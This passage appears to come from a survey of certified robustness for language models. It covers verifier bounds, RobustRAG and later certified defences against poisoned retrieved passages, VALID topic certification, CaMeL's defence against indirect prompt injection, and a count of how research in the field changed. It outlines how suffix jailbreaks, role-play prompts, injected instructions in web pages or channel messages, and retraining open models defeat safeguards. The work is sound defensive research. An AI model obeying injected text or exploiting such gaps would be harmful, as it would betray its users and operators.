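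Widening the box does not solve the problem, because a synonym may change the model's prediction. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction for 21% of their altered sentences, and no verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases. It is also unclear whether the prediction should stay the same, since a different word can reasonably lead to a different continuation.

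One can also build the region from real sentences. Zhang and colleagues took sets of five paraphrases with the same number of tokens and enclosed each set in one region, up to 3,500 times as wide as the small boxes. In the first layer of BERT-tiny, they proved that one head's most heavily weighted token stayed the same in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set. For the other head, the range was 0% to 57%.

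But anyone who has the five paraphrases can run the network on each of them. The proof is worth more than those tests only if the region also contains other sentences that people might write, and most points between two sentences match no text. Synonym substitution is a better use of a verifier, because the region for a 20-word sentence contains 10¹⁹ sentences, too many to test individually. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) applies zonotopes to synonym substitution, with gender bias and toxic text detection as its examples.

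None of these regions covers the jailbreaks in the previous two sections. The Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack adds a suffix instead of replacing words with synonyms, and the suffix can contain any tokens in the vocabulary. A verifier would need a region that includes every token at every added position, and bounds over a region that large would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything. A 400-token role-play prompt lies even further outside these regions because it differs from a plain request in nearly every word.

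### Bounds on the answers to one prompt

A verifier can also leave the prompt unchanged and bound the probability that the model's answer obeys a rule. This avoids embeddings and relaxations, because a language model computes the probability of every possible next token as it runs. The verifier follows the most likely continuations and adds up their probabilities, and the bounds tighten as it explores more answers. If the answers examined so far obey the rule with a total probability of 0.7 and break it with a total of 0.1, the true probability of obeying lies between 0.7 and 0.9, because the remaining 0.2 is unexplored.

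*BEAVER* (2025) is a deterministic verifier for language models. It only has to run the model, so it suits much larger models than verifiers that analyze a model's internals, although the number of possible answers multiplies with every token. Its result holds only for one exact prompt. If an attacker adds a single word, the verifier must start again, so it doesn't certify robustness.

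## What can be guaranteed about a system built around a language model?

Verifiers cannot yet prove much about a large language model itself. A developer can instead prove something about the system around it, for example that one bad document cannot change the answer, or that a stranger's text cannot trigger an action. These proofs use only the model's outputs, so they apply to models of any size.

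### One poisoned passage among ten

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine finds passages relevant to a question and the language model answers from them. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get a false claim or a hidden instruction into those passages. An ordinary system gives the model all the passages together, so a single corrupted one can control the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

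The attacker knows everything about the system and can insert up to k′ passages among the k retrieved, with any content and at any rank. The insertions push out the k′ lowest-ranked passages, so the proof starts from the k − k′ clean ones that remain. A question is certified if the final answer is correct whatever the attacker inserts. The certificate covers the answer itself, whereas erase-and-check certifies only a filter's label.

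For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, one of them inserted by the attacker. If the model picks A from six of the nine clean passages and B from the other three, the attacker's passage can add only one vote for B, so A still wins. In general, the answer is safe if the winner's lead among the clean passages is larger than k′. Unlike the votes over randomly altered prompts, this vote needs no sampling, and the certificate holds with certainty.

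Free-text answers are harder to combine because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. One method counts keywords, with each answer contributing a word at most once. It keeps the frequent words, and the model answers the question again from those words alone. For short answers, a word needs at least

min(0.2·n, 3)

mentions, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". With ten answers, the threshold is two. If "Everest" appears in seven clean answers, it always stays. If "Fuji" appears only in the poisoned answer, it drops out. The attacker can only affect words that exactly one clean answer contains, such as "Nepal", by repeating them. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues run the model on every combination of these borderline words and keep the worst result. They give up if there are more than 15, which would mean over 32,768 combinations.

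The second method works one token at a time. The model reads each passage separately, and the method adds up the probabilities it gives each possible next token. One poisoned passage can change any total by at most 1, so the leading token is safe if its lead is larger than k′. For longer answers, the method requires a wider lead. If no token has one, the method uses the token that the model would choose without any passages, which the attacker can't influence. The proof then follows every sequence of tokens that could result.

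The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with ten passages and one insertion. The first row uses the majority vote and the others use keywords. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the biographies, which another language model scored out of 100.

| Task | No passages | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 21 | 79 | 78 | 69 |
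| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 2 | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 10 | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Biographies | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Certified accuracy is close to ordinary accuracy when the answer is a label, but only about half of it when the answer is free text. Under an actual prompt injection attack on RealtimeQA, ordinary RAG answered 1% of questions correctly, and RobustRAG with keywords answered 64%. RobustRAG's accuracy under the strongest possible attack is therefore between 34%, the certified figure, and 64%. Each question-answering test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

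RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It makes ten calls to the model instead of one, but each call reads only one passage. Its main assumption is that useful clean passages outnumber poisoned ones, and when five of the ten passages are poisoned, certified accuracy is zero. It also doesn't suit questions that require combining facts from several passages. Certification needs passages known to be clean and a known correct answer, so it can be used to evaluate a system before release but not to check each answer during use.

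### From stickers to web pages

The idea of isolating the parts of an input and combining them safely comes from defences against adversarial patches, such as stickers that fool car vision systems. In a patch attack, the attacker may change every pixel within a small area by any amount. The first certified defence against patches used interval bound propagation, and another adapted smoothing.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why a patch covering 3% of an ImageNet photograph could make a standard network wrong 99.9% of the time. Each feature in the network's last convolutional layer depended on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole photograph, so a small patch could influence most of the features. The network then averaged the features, so a few extreme values could dominate the result. PatchGuard uses networks whose features each depend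 on a small region, such as 17 by 17 pixels, which limits how many features a patch can reach. It then detects and removes suspiciously large values before combining the rest.

RobustRAG is the clearest case of a method for image classifiers moving to language models. It uses the same two steps as PatchGuard, with passages in place of image regions. Chong Xiang led both projects, and Prateek Mittal worked on both. The RobustRAG paper cites PatchGuard among earlier certified defences and presents certified classification as a special case of its own definition of robustness. David Wagner, one of the three researchers behind the 2018 audit that broke most of the image defences it examined, also worked on RobustRAG.

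### Later certificates for retrieved text

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) argues that RobustRAG loses too much information by reducing answers to keywords or token probabilities. Xiang, Mittal and Tong Wu worked on both papers. In the 2025 tests with Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and without an attack, RobustRAG scored 56 for biographies, compared with 72.6 for ordinary RAG, and 51.4% on Natural Questions, compared with 58.4%.

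Their own method uses a second model to detect contradictions between the separate answers. It finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked documents, and gives those documents in full to the language model. The method scored 73 on the biographies and 60.2% on Natural Questions. With a prompt injection in the lowest-ranked of ten documents, it answered 59% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 52.2% for RobustRAG and 9.6% for ordinary RAG.

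But the guarantee is weaker. If the contradiction detector is perfect, the method keeps exactly the clean documents as long as fewer than half of all the documents are poisoned. If the detector makes mistakes, the theorem applies only when there are many documents, at most a fifth of them are poisoned, and the detector's error rates are within certain limits. The detector was right about 91% of the time on an ordinary test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. An attacker can write text to fool the detector, so the proof depends on an assumption about the attacker's text, as SmoothLLM's does.

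*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) criticises RobustRAG for running the model several times per question. Its method turns subsets of the retrieved passages into embeddings and finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of them, a technique adapted from randomized smoothing. Most subsets must be clean, which is checked with the same calculation as in randomized ablation. With ten passages in subsets of three, one poisoned passage leaves 84 of the 120 subsets clean, but two leave only 56, which is less than half. The paper proves that poisoning can move the combined embedding by no more than a calculated angle. The answer could still change, because the language model may respond differently after even a small move. With 20% of the passages poisoned on one dataset, the method had 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate, but these results cover only particular attacks.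 *RAGSentinel* (2026), another defence presented as certifiable, still uses RobustRAG as a baseline.

### Keeping a chatbot on its subject

The operator of a health chatbot may worry that users will trick it into unrelated work, such as planning tax fraud. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) looked for an upper limit on the probability of off-topic answers that holds for every possible prompt. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model G, which is trained only on text about the permitted subject and never receives the user's prompt.

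The main model L proposes an answer y, with N tokens, to the prompt x. VALID returns it only if

log₂( L(y|x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN

where k is a threshold that the developer sets. Otherwise it asks L for another answer, and it refuses after T failed attempts. An answer can pass the test only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), so the probability of proposing and returning y on one attempt can't exceed that amount. With T attempts, the limit is

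P(system returns y, given x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The right side doesn't contain the prompt, so the limit holds whatever the attacker writes.

Suppose L gives each token of a ten-token off-topic answer a probability of 0.1, while G gives each one 0.01. With k = 2 and T = 1, VALID rejects the answer because L's probability per token can be at most four times G's. If an attacker finds a prompt that raises L's probability, the ratio only gets larger. A prompt that lowers L's probability to 0.04 per token would get the answer accepted, but L would then propose it with a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁴, the highest the rule allows.

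In the medical experiment, L was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and G had 184 million. Emde and colleagues took the off-topic answers from a general question-answering dataset. They chose k so that VALID rejected 10% of medical answers, which put the limits for 95% of the off-topic answers below 10⁻¹⁰. Tighter limits lead to more wrong refusals. On PubMedQA, a medical test, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% when every listed off-topic answer had a limit of 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰. A question counted as correct if L chose the right option and VALID accepted the dataset's own long answer, so the scores don't directly measure the answers a user would receive.

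The certificate limits the probability of each answer separately, but an operator cares about the probability of any off-topic answer. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that summing over all off-topic answers is impractical. They use a finite list of examples instead, and a wording that isn't on the list may have a higher limit. They also suggest that a service with ten requests per second could tolerate a limit of about 10⁻⁹ if it accepted one off-topic answer a year. That calculation works for a single answer, but a thousand answers with the same limit could together appear a thousand times as often. In the ten-token example, the limits add up to about a million times the total probability that G gives to off-topic text, so G would have to keep that total well below one in a million.

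G also doesn't take the question as input. "Once a year" is a good answer about tax returns, so a tax chatbot might give it to someone who asks how often to shower. G can't reliably distinguish a correct medical answer from its opposite either, so a certified system may still give dangerous advice on its own subject.

### A program that untrusted text cannot rewrite

Assistants that send email or move money face indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the assistant will read. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to stop such instructions from having any effect, even if a model treats them as genuine. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

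CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts information, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. If a user asks the assistant to tell Bob about a meeting, the program might read the messages in a channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's address in them, and send him a message. An instruction hidden in the channel can't add a step that deletes files, because the program is already written by the time it reads the channel.

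In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) say a system has control-flow integrity if its choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may decide which existing branch of the plan runs, but it can't create a new one.

It can still change the values the program uses. In the example, the attacker might make the quarantined model return a different address for Bob. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy, a Python function that allows or blocks the call. A policy could forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

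The guarantee assumes that the user's request, the system's instructions and certain tools are trustworthy, that the interpreter works correctly, and that someone has written suitable policies. It covers the system's actions but not the truth of its answers, so if a poisoned web page leads the quarantined model to write a false summary, the user may still receive it.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, while its task performance remained "comparable". That description doesn't show how many tasks CaMeL's restrictions made impossible.

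CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule about a whole task, such as "resolve every incident ticket before finishing". It may also spend many model calls on a plan that is bound to fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a finite set of states and use a model checker, a standard tool of formal verification, to test such rules before anything runs. If a rule fails, the checker produces a counterexample, which the privileged model can use to repair the plan. The translation allows loop behaviour that the real program doesn't have, so the checker may reject some safe plans.

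Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee doesn't carry over to systems of several agents, because one agent's untrusted data can reach another agent as a trusted instruction. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, combining individually protected agents isn't enough whenever a tool returns untrusted data. Their fix sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with the fix. They ran these tests without security policies, so the results concern only the order and choice of actions. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

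### Failure rates over a distribution of prompts

Developers can also draw prompts at random from a stated distribution, count the failures and calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate. *Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for describing such distributions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the idea to filters that use a language model to detect attacks. If a filter misses k of m sampled attacks, the upper limit is

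Beta⁻¹(1 − β; k + 1, m − k)

where β is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of a standard probability distribution. With β = 0.05, a filter that misses none of 300 attacks has a true miss rate of at most about 1%, and one that misses five has a rate of at most about 3.5%.

This is the Clopper–Pearson method, which randomized smoothing also uses. In smoothing the verifier draws the noise samples itself, but here the samples are attacks, so the limit holds only if future attacks come independently from the same distribution. An attacker can break that assumption by finding one prompt that the filter misses and sending it every time.

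### Certified robustness or computer security?

The two traditions differ in how much their proofs depend on the model's behaviour. Whether RobustRAG can certify a question depends on how the model answers from the clean passages, so a better model can raise certified accuracy. CaMeL's control-flow guarantee is the same for every request, regardless of how good either model is, and a better model only helps it complete more tasks.

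CaMeL's methods come from computer security. Nikolaou and colleagues trace its information tracking to work from 1977 and 1982, and control-flow integrity was already used to defend ordinary programs. CaMeL limits what an attacker can do after fooling a model, whereas certified robustness tries to prove that the attacker can't fool it.

Domain certification has a more mixed origin. Emde and colleagues class it as a certified defence, but distinguish its limits, which hold for all prompts, from certificates that cover changes to one input. They adapted their rejection rule from a 2023 method for stopping models from reproducing copyrighted text. The rule limits how many times more likely an answer can be under L than under G, much like the differential privacy inequality behind the 2018 PixelDP certificates for images. VALID enforces its limit by discarding answers that violate it, while PixelDP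 uses noise.

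## Did papers and researchers leave certified robustness?

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of papers on certified robustness, so we have to estimate the size of the field from counts of wider topics, the history of its specialist meetings, and what its founders have worked on since 2023.

### Why the papers are hard to count

The field never settled on a name. Gowal and colleagues wrote about "verifiably robust" models, Zhang and colleagues about "robustness certification", and Katz and colleagues about verifying networks. A title search for "certified robustness" would miss all three of these founding papers. Adding "provable", "verification" and "randomized smoothing" to the search would find more of the field's papers, but also more papers on other subjects.

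Searching for "robustness" alone is worse. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, began with 35,800 articles from 2012 to 2022, and only about 1,800, or 5%, remained after its team screened the abstracts. Some of the excluded papers used "robustness" in its signal-processing sense, and others required expert knowledge of fields such as health care. "Adversarial robustness" is a better search term but still unreliable. For *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, a first screening left 277 papers that were relevant or possibly relevant, and closer reading reduced them to 71. The search had also returned papers about blockchains, which have to withstand dishonest miners.

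The best running count of papers covers adversarial examples as a whole. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the 2018 audit of image defences, kept a public list that had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda has continued the list with a classifier trained on his entries, and by 1 September 2026 it had added 2,806 papers in just under a year (Waseda University, 2026). In 2023 Mangal and colleagues conservatively estimated that arXiv, where most researchers post their papers, would probably have more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness by 2024.

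That is more than twice the yearly average of a little under 1,200 since Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013. Research on attacks and defences has clearly not collapsed, but the totals don't show whether it peaked in 2024 or 2025. The classifier also counts some loosely related papers. Its August 2026 list includes one on preventing the tracking of people who browse the web over the anonymity network Tor.

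Few of the listed papers offer certificates. Of the 226 papers in the August list, the classifier ranked about 145 highest, and only four of those have "certified" or "certifiable" in their titles. One defends robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. Two are the papers on multi-turn conversations and on retrieved documents discussed earlier. The last is about "statistically certified" neurons that make a language model refuse, and its title doesn't make clear whether it certifies robustness. None of the four is about ordinary image classifiers.

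One month of titles is a small sample, and it probably misses papers on verifiers that don't discuss attacks. Researchers still published work on image classifiers in 2026, including the billion-parameter Lipschitz networks and the studies of certified training by Melis and by Kaulen. The sample does suggest that researchers who study attacks now use "certified" mostly for language models and related systems.

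### More papers can mean a smaller share

Even a reliable count would need careful interpretation, because the conferences have grown so fast. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts the main-track papers that five large conferences accepted each year. The table adds up its figures for the three general machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and shows how many papers a topic needed for a 1% share.

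| Year | Accepted papers | Papers needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,964 | 20 |
| 2019 | 2,697 | 27 |
| 2020 | 3,665 | 37 |
| 2021 | 4,371 | 44 |
| 2022 | 5,012 | 50 |
| 2023 | 6,656 | 67 |
| 2024 | 8,933 | 89 |
| 2025 | 12,391 | 124 |

Suppose a topic had 20 papers in 2018 and 60 in 2025, while its share of all papers fell by half. More people would be working on it than ever, but someone browsing the conference programme would think it was dying. The growth in accepted papers has continued. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,357 papers, compared with 3,704 the year before, so a topic needed 45% more papers there just to keep its share.

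A topic can lose share at a conference without losing papers, as machine translation did at ACL, the main conference on language processing. Its papers there peaked at 64 in 2019, and Khanbayov and Kurban describe the numbers as flat since 2022. Over the same three years, ACL's accepted papers rose from 1,651 to 4,547, so machine translation's share fell by almost two-thirds. Certified robustness may have followed the same course, but we don't have the yearly numbers to confirm it.

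Language models are only part of the reason for certified robustness's falling share of papers. Until 2022, the five conferences published fewer than 340 papers a year with "language model" among their keywords. In 2025 they published 3,720, or 19% of the total. But the number of other papers also nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so a topic with constant output would have lost almost half its share even without the language model papers.

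A hand count in *Adversarial for Good?* (2021), a study of how researchers describe the social effects of their work, found 91 papers on robustness at NeurIPS 2020, or 4.8% of the 1,898 accepted. This gives a baseline for robustness in general, since only some of the 91 concern certificates, such as one on networks that process graphs. Others deal with natural changes in data or with measuring uncertainty. Robustness would have needed about 250 papers at NeurIPS 2025 to keep the same share, but nobody appears to have repeated the count.

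*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together grew from 18% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. The paper connects the change with the arrival of chat models, which led to more research on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and on safeguards.

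The 2020 figures are probably based on very few papers. The smallest total that gives both 55.9% for interpretability and 17.6% for another group is 34 papers, and 18% of 34 is about six. The direction of the change is therefore easier to believe than its size. The change is also weak evidence about proofs, because the category includes every kind of attack and defence, but it makes it unlikely that researchers lost interest in robustness itself.

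### A workshop that became a symposium

The specialist meetings have continued without a break. The verification community's mailing list, *vnn-list*, has announcements for the second FoMLAS workshop, in New York in June 2019, and the third, in July 2020. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) cites the proceedings of the sixth FoMLAS workshop. It also cites a paper from the first Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning (WFVML), in 2022, so the community had two workshops for a time.

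In April 2024, Guy Katz of the Reluplex team invited papers for the "7th International Symposium on AI Verification", or SAIV. FoMLAS had reached its sixth edition the year before, so the number makes sense only if SAIV continued the FoMLAS series. The organisers have since restarted the count, as Ladner and colleagues call the 2026 meeting in Lisbon the third SAIV. FoMLAS was a workshop attached to a larger conference, while SAIV is a symposium with its own name, although it still meets alongside CAV.

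A grander title doesn't prove growth, and the announcements don't show how many papers each meeting accepted. The mailing list is a rough measure of activity. It had 27 conversations between April 2019 and February 2026, including six in 2019, one in 2023 and six in 2025. The low point, 2023, was also the year VNN-COMP had its fewest teams.

The subjects changed as well. In 2019, half of the conversations were advertisements for research jobs, two of them in Marta Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford. In 2025, all but one were about the competition or its language for properties, VNN-LIB. The list appears to have become mainly a place for VNN-COMP announcements. That could mean that the community narrowed, but people may also just advertise jobs elsewhere now. There are too few conversations to tell which.

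Researchers are still widening the range of verification tools. *NNV3* (2026) extends Vanderbilt University's verifier NNV to new kinds of network and new applications. It cites earlier proofs for networks that classify video, analyse time series and detect malware, and a verification library that MathWorks sells for MATLAB. This looks like a small engineering field with steady support, which is hard to see from the programmes of the large machine-learning conferences.

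### Where the founders went

Several founders of the field stayed. Huan Zhang, who introduced CROWN in 2018, now advises the α,β-CROWN team at the University of Illinois. In 2026 the team had nine members, including a student co-leader, Xiangru Zhong, and it thanked five more people for work on the verifier that year. Martin Vechev, whose group at ETH Zurich built some of the early verifiers, worked in 2025 on dual randomized smoothing and on CTBench, a library for certified training. Katz was still organising the field's meetings in 2024.

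Younger researchers have also joined the field and taken on central roles, and the competition no longer depends on its founders to run it. Tobias Ladner and Konstantin Kaulen share first authorship of the 2026 competition report.

Other researchers applied the idea of a certificate to language models. Soheil Feizi, who had developed randomized ablation with Alexander Levine, worked on erase-and-check with Aounon Kumar. Eric Wong, who had published one of the first methods of certified training with Zico Kolter in 2018, co-wrote SmoothLLM with three other researchers in 2023.

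Alexander Robey, who led the SmoothLLM project, made this move within a single doctorate. Robey's 2024 thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, begins with adversarial training for image classifiers and goes on to changes that occur naturally, such as differences between medical images from different hospitals. One chapter develops a verifier for networks with S-shaped units such as the sigmoid. It starts with a rough approximation made of straight lines and refines it where it produces a false counterexample. The last part is entirely about jailbreaks. Wong and Kolter were both on the thesis committee.

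The three chapters in that last part cover the PAIR attack, SmoothLLM and the benchmark JailbreakBench. Only SmoothLLM comes with a guarantee, which is conditional. So even a researcher who brought certificates to language models spent much of his time in that area on attacks and ways to measure them.

Some founders of certified robustness have worked on language models without using certificates. Kolter, one of the three inventors of Gaussian randomized smoothing, helped introduce the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack in 2023, as did Carlini and Matt Fredrikson. Carlini and Florian Tramèr set the record for certified accuracy on ImageNet in 2022 and later criticized how researchers study attacks on language models.

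The groups overlap, however. Fredrikson helped build both that attack and the billion-parameter Lipschitz networks of 2026. Carlini and Tramèr both worked on CaMeL, whose guarantee comes from computer security. Their careers suggest that researchers can work on language models without giving up proofs, though the proofs may concern a different part of the system.

It is harder to tell whether Jeremy Cohen, Aditi Raghunathan, Sven Gowal, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Mathias Lecuyer and Gagandeep Singh left certified robustness without a full search of their recent papers. A few careers also can't show what happened to the whole field, because well-known researchers have more freedom to change topics than most, and their moves attract more attention than those of the students who replace them.

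### The reasons researchers give

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) give the fullest explanation of what changed. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, first posted in 2025 and published at ICML 2026, they argue that problems of attack and defence have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They call robustness to small l_p changes largely unsolved after a decade of work, and don't claim that researchers moved on because they had solved it.

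Their argument about definitions explains why certificates don't transfer easily to language models. An image classifier should give different answers to different pictures, so changing a picture of a cat into one of a dog is not an attack. Researchers therefore only let the attacker make small changes to an original picture. But a harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt, and there is no natural radius to certify.

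The attacker may also have more power than a certificate allows for. Someone who downloads an open language model can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. The same attack on an image classifier would be pointless, because anyone who can retrain a network can make it as inaccurate as they like. A certificate covers one fixed network, so it no longer applies once the attacker has changed that network.

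Evaluation is also a problem. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can look almost perfect. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce and would invalidate a certificate computed from a model's answers.

Rando and colleagues see "little hope" of building defences for language models on principled foundations. They conclude that none of the usual methods, including external classifiers and random changes to the prompt, gives security that anyone can analyse or quantify in a well-defined way. This goes too far, since erase-and-check has a provable detection rate against short suffixes. But the claim holds for an attacker who can write anything, the case that matters most to companies running chatbots.

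Rando and colleagues also discuss several replies to their position. One is that researchers have finally moved from artificial problems to real security problems, and that certified robustness was a useful exercise but never the goal. Another is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than preventing adversarial examples, since the model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, so it remains difficult even to define what it would mean for a model never to give those answers.

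Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and that several layers of imperfect protection may be enough. Rando and colleagues accept that protection against typical attacks may have improved, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. Certified robustness has always been about the worst case, so a company that is content with fewer successful attacks has little reason to want a proof, and neither do researchers who want to help it.

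People who stayed also have reasons, such as Mangal and colleagues' view that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. Cullen and colleagues doubt that certificates make models secure today, but they describe their paper as a call to arms to other certification researchers and propose steps towards practical use. These are all published arguments, not surveys of why people changed topics. Funding, jobs and the appeal of a new subject may have mattered just as much.

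Rando and colleagues say research that exposes real vulnerabilities can be useful even when nobody can define harm exactly. For research meant to improve scientific understanding, they still recommend formal sub-problems that people can study rigorously, as l_p perturbations once were for images. One of their examples is a jailbreak limited to a prefix of fixed length, and they observe that researchers have largely avoided such limits. Erase-and-check works under nearly the same limit, with a suffix instead of a prefix.
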